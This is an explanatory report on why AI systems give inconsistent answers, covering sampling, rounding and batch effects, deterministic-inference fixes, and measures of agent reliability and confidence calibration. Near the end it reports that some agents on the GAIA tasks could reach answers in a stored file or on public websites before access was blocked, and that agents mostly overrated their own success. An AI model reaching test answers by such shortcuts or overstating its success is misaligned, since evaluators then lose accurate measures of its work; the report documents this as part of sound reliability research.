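# Why AI systems give inconsistent information, and how confidence measures help operators use it

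## What operators need from an AI system's output

An artificial intelligence (AI) system built by machine learning learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by people. Developers run a training program that adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model's outputs roughly fit the examples. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, describes the result of training as an approximate mapping between inputs and outputs.

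An AI system can give different answers to the same request from one run to the next, and its answers can also change when somebody rewords the request, updates the model or uses the system in new surroundings. Some of these answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often looks much like a right one. The operator is the person who receives the system's output at work and decides what to do with it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's options as acting on the output, verifying it or deferring.

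To choose well among these, the operator needs to know how far to rely on a particular output. Developers attach confidence scores to outputs for this purpose. Each score is a number between 0 and 1, presented as the chance that the output is correct. The score does not make the output repeatable. At best, the operator can use it to judge how far to rely on that output, even though a second run might have produced a different one.

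The following example and all its numbers are invented. A maintenance department photographs machine parts and passes 1,000 images a day to an inspection aid. The aid labels each image "damage" or "no damage" and gives a confidence score. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, then writes a short summary of the finding for the operator, a technician.

### From input to output

The labelling model receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many stages, using values fixed during training, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible output.

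In the last stage, the model compares the input, which it has condensed into one list of numbers, with a list learned in training for each possible output. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products to get that output's logit, which is higher when the match is closer. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support system. The model condenses the customer's message to two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the option "look up the order" has the learned numbers 2.0 and 1.0, so its logit is 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5.

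A logit can be positive or negative, and a set of logits need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all. For three options with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first is:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

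Suppose the language model is partway through a summary that so far reads "The part shows a", and the only possible next words are "crack", "scratch" and "dent", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

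The probabilities also add up to 1 whatever the input. If the labelling model were given a photograph of a cat, softmax would still divide all the probability between "damage" and "no damage". So whether a softmax probability can be used as a confidence score depends on how often the model is right when it produces that figure.

A labelling model normally turns its probabilities into an output by choosing the most probable label, without any randomness. A language model needs more steps because it produces text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model scores every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete.

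The software can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, "scratch" will follow "The part shows a" in about a quarter of runs. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the summary may differ too, including any recommendation at the end.

A setting called sampling temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits, which favours the leading token, and a high temperature narrows them. The probabilities for the three continuations above are as follows.

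| Sampling temperature | "crack" | "scratch" | "dent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top token only) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Zero is a special case, since nothing can be divided by it. Software usually treats it as an instruction to decode greedily.

A different token sometimes changes only the wording of an output, but it can also change what the system does. Many systems now work as agents, so the language model's text triggers steps such as a database search or a payment. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent has four possible next steps. With the same model and message, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance that the agent denies the customer's request from about 2% to about 8%.

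Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives a range from 0 to 2 but notes that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that requests that set the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. On Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, any value other than the default returns an error. A department that plans to make its summaries more consistent by setting the temperature to zero may be unable to do so.

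### Deterministic, repeatable, reliable, correct

People often use these four words as if each implied the next. None of them does.

A process is deterministic if exactly the same inputs and internal state can produce only one output. Its output is repeatable if a person who makes the same request again under the same stated conditions sees the same result. A deterministic process can still give different results when an unstated condition changes. For example, greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the technician may still get a new summary because the supplier has replaced the model, the aid has pulled a different document from its files, or tiny differences in the arithmetic have changed which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

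Sampling can still be repeatable. Computers generally draw their random numbers from a formula that gives the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, sample from the same prompt with the same seed and should produce identical text. The demonstration runs on an ordinary processor, and the user controls all the conditions. A commercial service gives its customers much less control. OpenAI lists its seed setting as deprecated and warns, "Determinism is not guaranteed."

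Reliability is a broader concept. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is only meaningful if somebody has defined failure, specified the operating conditions and documented the evidence. A technician can learn very little from the claim "The inspection aid is reliable" without knowing whether a missed hairline crack counts as a failure and whether the claim covers photographs taken at night.

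An output is correct if it matches the facts, but a system can produce a correct output without being reliable. Pan and colleagues apply a stricter standard than most people would, counting a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person without giving an answer. Reliability depends on more than the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing, even though each component seems to have worked.

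Average accuracy also cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Suppose the inspection aid mislabels 50 of a day's 1,000 images. If all 50 show wet surfaces, the technician can learn to examine wet parts by hand, but if the errors could be in any image, the technician has to examine everything or accept that some will be missed.

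Mistaking consistency for correctness probably does the most harm, because people naturally trust a system that keeps giving the same answer. A system can consistently repeat a wrong answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a test on clinical questions, Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the models and also the least accurate. On 77 of 200 questions in one set, it chose the same wrong option under all five versions of the prompt. Larger systems can also be consistently wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), two systems called Jev and Astra labelled legal documents, and each kept to a single label on 28 of 30 items across repeated conditions. Five of Jev's 28 settled labels were wrong, as were six of Astra's.

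Agreement between runs still carries some information. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyses 8,000 runs of agents built on four models. With all four, the agents were right more often on tasks where they took much the same steps each time. On the hardest questions, the relation reversed for three of the four, and 52 of the 61 consistent cases scored as incorrect. The high error rate is partly a result of the study's definition, which classed a question as hard when the models mostly got it wrong. The reversal is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that agreement is least trustworthy on the cases where an operator would most like to rely on it.

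An AI system may also word the same finding differently from one run to the next, which is harmless, but a strict test of repeatability will still flag it. One run of the inspection aid might produce "a hairline crack near the upper bolt" and the next "a fine crack close to the top bolt". Hydari and Iqbal recommend separating variation in wording from variation in action for this reason, and they warn that the amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether the action has changed. In a database query, for example, a few extra characters can bring pending accounts into a search that should cover only active ones.

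### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" also has several meanings, including the confidence score, which is the number attached to a single output, and the operator's own certainty. A technician may feel sure that a part is sound after twenty years of inspecting such parts, regardless of the score, or only because the screen shows 0.97. A designer who changes the score or the operator's certainty does not necessarily change the other.

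The remaining meaning concerns the whole system. Before the department puts the aid into service, an assurer has to judge whether the evidence justifies relying on it for this job. Dstl describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, into a logical argument that shows decision makers how much confidence a system merits. The evidence should include results from determined attempts to make the system misbehave, and in Dstl's view an assurer who finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Assurance is not a guarantee, and it needs revisiting whenever the system or its surroundings change.

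High confidence of one kind does not guarantee high confidence of another. An assurer would have good reason to doubt an aid that attached 0.99 to every label, but might have a good deal of confidence in one with many scores near 0.6, if the low scores reliably identified the photographs that a person should check again.

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely scores match outcomes. If scores are well calibrated, 80% of the labels scored 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct labels from wrong ones. A system can have one property without the other. Suppose the aid gave all 1,000 of the day's images a score of 0.8 and labelled 800 correctly. Its calibration would be perfect over the day, but the technician would have no idea which 200 labels to distrust. If it instead gave every correct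 label 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, the technician could separate them perfectly once someone had found the cutoff. The scores would still be poorly calibrated, because the labels scored 0.6 would always be correct and those scored 0.5 would always be wrong.

### From the model to the technician

Before a score can guide anyone, engineers have to measure how often the model gives a different label or summary when the same image is entered twice. Retraining, a supplier's update or a new camera may then change that behaviour, so the assurer has to work out which of the earlier test results still apply.

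Somebody also has to compare the scores with what inspectors found on the parts and correct scores that run too high or too low. The written summary needs separate treatment because the language model's probabilities concern the next token, and a sentence made of highly probable tokens can be false. The department may also want a guarantee, such as a limit on the share of errors, but it would hold only while conditions stay close to those in which engineers tested it.

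The technician sees a confidence score on the screen, but habit, time pressure and what they see on the part itself also influence their decision. The department needs a rule for which parts can return to service and which need a second look, based on their scores. The rule has to allow for the fact that some damaged parts will still get a high score for "no damage".

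## Why an unchanged model answers the same request differently

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is deliberate, because the software samples tokens unless the temperature is zero. Developers allow this partly because text built only from top-ranked tokens can become repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note. They describe sampling as picking a point on a line from 0 to 1. Each token gets a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and adds the token whose stretch contains it. In the inspection aid's summary, "crack" would occupy the line from 0 to 0.665, "scratch" from 0.665 to 0.910 and "dent" the rest, so the number 0.7 would produce "scratch".

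The same model often gives different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw and should make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes the best-known test. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City".

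### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The computer rounds the result of each addition to fit this format, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case in which a is 0.1, b is 10²⁰ and c is −10²⁰. Adding a and b first gives 10²⁰, because 0.1 is far too small to change the rounded result, and adding c then gives 0. Adding b and c first gives 0, and adding a then gives 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

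Language models are especially prone to rounding differences because they usually run on 16-bit numbers, which keep few digits. In the common BF16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to push the total up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it rounds back to 1 again after adding 0.0027. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total.

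### Thread timing or server load

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two identical requests. A common explanation has been that the order depends on timing. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small processors, or cores, that work at the same time. If a hundred cores each add a number to one shared total, the numbers are added in the order the cores finish. In Yuan and colleagues' version of this explanation, the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order.

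Thinking Machines Lab accepts that such operations exist but says that a language model typically uses none of them to compute an answer. Programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed, for example by giving each core a whole sum or by combining partial sums in a set order. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time, although many cores worked in parallel and rounded their results.

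The lab attributes the different answers to server load. A GPU processes requests more efficiently together, so the server groups them into batches that change as requests arrive and finish. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide the work differently depending on the batch's size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, from one user's request. When the request is alone on the server, the software splits the sum to keep two cores busy. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the software adds the two results. When the batch contains four requests, there are enough sums to keep the cores busy without splitting any, so a single core adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The user's result is therefore (a + b) + (c + d) when the server is quiet and ((a + b) + c) + d when it is busy, and the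 two can round differently.

The server is therefore deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same answers. This doesn't help the technician much, because they cannot see or control what other customers are sending. Switching to another kind of processor would not help either, because servers that run on those also vary their batch sizes.

Two experiments give the lab's account good support. When its engineers replaced the standard kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, got a similar result with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that sets of 50 trials produced between one and 18 different outputs in normal mode and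 only one in deterministic mode.

### From a small shift to a different answer

A different order of addition usually changes the logits very slightly, and the top token stays the same. When two tokens are nearly tied, however, a slight change can alter which one ranks first. Yuan and colleagues gave the same model the same question twice. In one run, it assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word each time, and the model continued from a different text.

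A fixed seed does not prevent this. Suppose the draw for the inspection summary is 0.6648, and any draw below 0.6650 produces "crack". If rounding lowers that cutoff to 0.6645, the same draw produces "scratch".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences spread. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, ran them again in changing batches, and compared the first 512 tokens of each pair of answers. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first differing token, most pairs differed again almost immediately. One changed token early in a long answer can change most of what follows, and in an agent it can change which action the system takes.

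To measure the effect on test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The largest effect was on a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the 12 settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

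AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three questions. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in 32-bit. The 12 settings also differed in hardware, so the 9.15 points do not measure the effect of server load alone.

Individual answers can change a lot even when the overall score is stable. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers in BF16 diverged at some point when the settings changed, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. Operators work with individual answers, so the 90% figure is probably more relevant to them than the score, although many of those differences would only affect wording.

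The extra digits in 32-bit arithmetic make a swap much less likely, but the order of addition can still change. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's learned numbers in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, one layer at a time. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

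### Keeping the order fixed

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch invariance, meaning the result for one request does not depend on how many others the server computes with it. Operations that treat each number separately already have this property in the usual software, but the lab had to rewrite three that involve long sums.

The simplest is RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the model at a manageable size. It divides each number in a list by the square root of the list's mean square and multiplies the result by a learned weight w:

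yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The order of addition matters in the sum of squares. In a large batch, each core can process a whole list. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so an efficient kernel splits each list between several cores, which changes the order. The easiest fix is never to split a list, although this makes small batches run more slowly.

Matrix multiplication accounts for much of a language model's computation, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. In a standard kernel, each core computes a rectangular block of results. For small batches, the kernel may also split individual sums or switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. The lab's version uses the same arrangement for every batch size and runs about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

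Attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one, is harder to keep consistent. Its sums run over all the earlier tokens, so they grow with the text. The server keeps intermediate results for those tokens in a cache, and it may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four blocks and groups the additions differently.

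The lab's version puts the new tokens into the cache before it starts adding, so the layout is always the same. It also uses a fixed piece size when it splits a long sum across several cores. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to fill four cores, and split them differently when the load changes. With a fixed size of 256, the pieces are always 256, 256, 256 and 232.

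Batch-invariant software makes the server slower. In the lab's speed test, a small Qwen model produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with the standard software and in 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. That is 62% more time, which reduces throughput by 38%. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, also measured as extra time, which corresponds to a throughput loss of about 26%.

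Other measurements vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% in bulk processing. Zhao and colleagues, who tested much larger models, found that batch-invariant kernels reduced it by up to 74%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its developers' own deterministic kernels increased response time by only about 1.8%. The slowdown evidently depends on the model, the hardware and how much work has gone into the kernels, so a buyer would need to measure it on their own system.

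### Checking the text afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that do not need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 simultaneous requests on SGLang, and only one needed a repeatable answer. Switching to deterministic mode for that one request cut the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

An alternative, LLM-42, writes the text with the normal fast kernels and checks it before the user sees it. After generating a short run of tokens, the system runs them through the same model again in a fixed-size window, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, the system releases them. If it finds a mismatch, the system keeps the tokens before that point, takes the next token from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the cached results with those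 from the check, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

Checking is quicker than writing because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them in parallel. The main choice is window size. Larger windows make checking more efficient per token, but the system must recompute more text after a mismatch. It recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests together. More than half of requests needed no correction, and in the test with 11 requests LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

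The check does not make the text more accurate. Both versions come from the same model with slightly different rounding, and LLM-42 ensures that the user always gets the same one.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead keeps the batch the same size. It processes each prompt on its own, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while the model is writing. The standard kernels therefore always process the same shape and can keep their speed. In their tests, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant systems. It guarantees consistent output only for one type of hardware, one set of software versions and a fixed division of the model between GPUs. Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit approach offers no such guarantee, but it reduced variation between types and numbers of GPUs.

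### What is available in late 2026

An organisation that runs its own model can now switch on a deterministic mode in the main open-source serving programs. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the supported hardware and tested models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default.

Much of the demand for reproducible output comes from developers who train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them, and small numerical differences between these two stages can disrupt training. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when engineers left the differences uncorrected, but training went smoothly when the two stages matched exactly.

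The modes do not yet work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits from both programs, bit by bit, while varying how the server did the work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed every comparison with one attention kernel. With another, the logits matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens the model had generated one at a time and the same tokens read in as a prompt. Results on Gemma 3 4B were worse. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly on that model, using the FlashAttention 3 kernel for vLLM and SGLang.

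| Software and mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt split differently (of 90) | Generated or read in (of 384) | Cache reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

This test is very strict, since a difference in the last digit of one logit counts as a mismatch, though it would rarely change the text. vLLM's developers also list a Gemma 2 model among those they have tested, but no Gemma 3 model. Still, the results show that operators can't rely on a setting called "deterministic" without testing their particular model and configuration. Qin and colleagues themselves built Vosti, the system that passed every comparison. They proved mathematically that, under stated assumptions about the underlying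 software, its output does not depend on how the server schedules the work. Vosti runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Customers of commercial services have fewer options. In mid-2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* offered "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who kept the seed and all other settings the same. OpenAI's responses can include a system fingerprint, a code that helps customers notice when the company has changed its configuration. The fingerprint identifies a configuration, so it presumably doesn't show how busy the server was. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, offers a seed on the same "best effort" terms and warns that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less repeatable. That fits the mechanism, because each extra token is another chance for a near tie to go the other way.

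OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and may remove it. The company recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a user on its developer forum reports finding no way to set a seed in Responses (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*).

### Whether determinism hides the spread of answers

Some researchers think developers should not aim for identical outputs. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is by nature a set of probabilities over many possible answers, and that showing only one hides how uncertain the model is. They report that tests based on a single deterministic answer underestimated both what models could do and how easily they failed. Rare dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many answers and varied the prompts. Some methods of improving accuracy also depend on varied outputs, because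 they generate several lines of reasoning and take the most common answer.

Tests that always produce the same output can miss rare but dangerous failures. Suppose the inspection aid's language model would wrongly recommend returning a cracked part to service in 2% of sampled summaries. A tester who uses greedy decoding with a fixed order of addition will see the same summary on every run, probably a safe one. Sampling 100 summaries independently would give the tester about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing the dangerous recommendation at least once.

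But this is an argument against relying on greedy decoding, which a repeatable system doesn't have to use. In SGLang's deterministic mode, different seeds give different answers, but each seed gives the same answer every time. The tester can run seeds 1 to 100, see the same kind of spread as with ordinary sampling, and then rerun seed 37 as often as needed to find out why it produced the dangerous recommendation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, and fixed seeds are compatible with one of the goals they prefer, a stable distribution of answers.

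Numerical variation is also a poor guide to what else a model might have written. The 992-to-8 split in the Feynman answers depended on how the batches moved two close logits, so different traffic could have produced a different split. It does not mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 99.2%. The same rounding can slightly alter a confidence score for reasons unrelated to the part in the photograph.

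Joshi and colleagues' warning applies to a department that sets the temperature to zero, gets the same summary twice and concludes that the model could not have produced a different one. The technician will usually see only one summary per part, so someone has to sample alternative summaries before the aid goes into service.

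## How repeatability is measured and how repeatable current systems are

When a system attempts the same tasks many times, its average accuracy doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks each time. Two measures help show this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and each run is independent of the others. Over five runs:

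pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but it will succeed in all five only about a third of the time. A second agent might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Like the first agent, it would have an average accuracy of 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5, averaged over the tasks, would also be 80%.

Pass@k makes sense when something, such as automated tests for a computer program, can pick out the successful attempt. The technician who receives one summary per part has no such check, so pass^k is closer to what they need to know.

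Testers can estimate both pass^4 and pass@4 from a modest number of runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected six answers to each question and calculated what would happen if they drew four at random. If five of the six answers are correct, five of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100% because every group contains a correct answer.

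### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency, which gives an agent credit for failing every time as well as for succeeding every time. For each task t, they take the share of runs that succeeded, pₜ, and then average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Four successes in five runs give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because (−1)² is also 1. The formula uses only whether each run succeeded, so five different wrong answers would also score 1.

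When an inconsistent agent is run only a few times, its score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, and over thousands of runs it would come close. But five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes they all agree by chance. With five runs, this agent has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 1, a 5 in 16 chance of scoring 0.36 and a 10 in 16 chance of scoring 0.04, for an average of 0.2. In general, the expected score for a task is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true success rate and K is the number of runs.

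This formula corrects an error in an earlier version of the study. The researchers had compared a variance adjusted for small samples with one that was not, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Consistency scores from the earlier version are not comparable with the current ones.

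### Longer tasks and reworded requests

Small differences matter more when a system takes many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it finishes a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, since they sometimes correct their mistakes. But a slightly different search query may bring up a different web page, which can change what the agent does next.

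Users also rarely word a request the same way twice. To test this effect, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They also changed the format of the data that agents received, but not its content. In one airline example, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", the departure time 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole record was wrapped in an extra layer of labels.

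They scored robustness by dividing accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, and counted any ratio above 1 as 1. This score can miss a good deal of instability. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 26 tasks with the original wording and 20 after the rewording, but five of the second 20 are tasks it failed before. Its robustness would be 1, although the rewording changed the outcome of ten tasks.

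The rewritten instructions do not always require the same work, either. One sample question in the study asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewrite names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

### Fifteen agents, two sets of tasks

The study covers agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the company's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

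The researchers ran every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that any variation would come from other sources, such as batch effects. They left reasoning models at their default settings.

The researchers also gave each of the agents' tool calls a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. Most agents scored close to 1 on this test and on the test with changed data formats. The fault test was fairly gentle, though. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent.

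Rewording questions reduced agents' success more than broken tools did. On GAIA, robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for those tasks. An agent that scores 0.66 succeeds about a third less often when users phrase their questions differently. Most of the leading models were more robust on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas an agent on the open web may run a completely different search.

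Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on 12.9% of attempts, tied for the highest score because it failed so consistently. The same model can be much more consistent on one kind of work than another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Overall consistency covers the agent's outcomes, its actions, and its use of time, money and computing.

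The researchers compared actions across runs by measuring how often an agent used each type of action and, separately, how many changes it would take to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve the same problem in more ways.

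After each task, the agent rated its own chance of having succeeded. The calibration score is 1 when these ratings match actual success rates. The discrimination score is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent rated the success higher, so random ratings would score about 0.5.

The table compares two pairs of older and newer models. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

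| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved in both pairs, as it did in recent models generally. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but got worse between the two Gemini models on GAIA. An operator using Gemini 3.5 Flash would have a better idea of how often it succeeds than before, but a much worse idea of which answers to check. Even on τ-bench, agents were mostly overconfident, and for most models, setting aside the tasks with low confidence ratings did little to raise accuracy on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

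The τ-bench scores rest on very few observations and appear to come from three runs per task, although Rabanser and colleagues describe five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (26 × 3), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency. The two GPT models' consistency scores, 0.795 and 0.829 before rounding, then match mixed results on six and five of the 26 tasks, respectively, so the newer model's gain in consistency would amount to a single task.

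Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They acknowledge that two sets of tasks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each set with only one agent program, the software that connects a model to its tools. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. On GAIA, some agents could reach the answers in a stored file or on public websites, and Princeton blocked this access before publishing the final results.

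### Whether capability brings reliability

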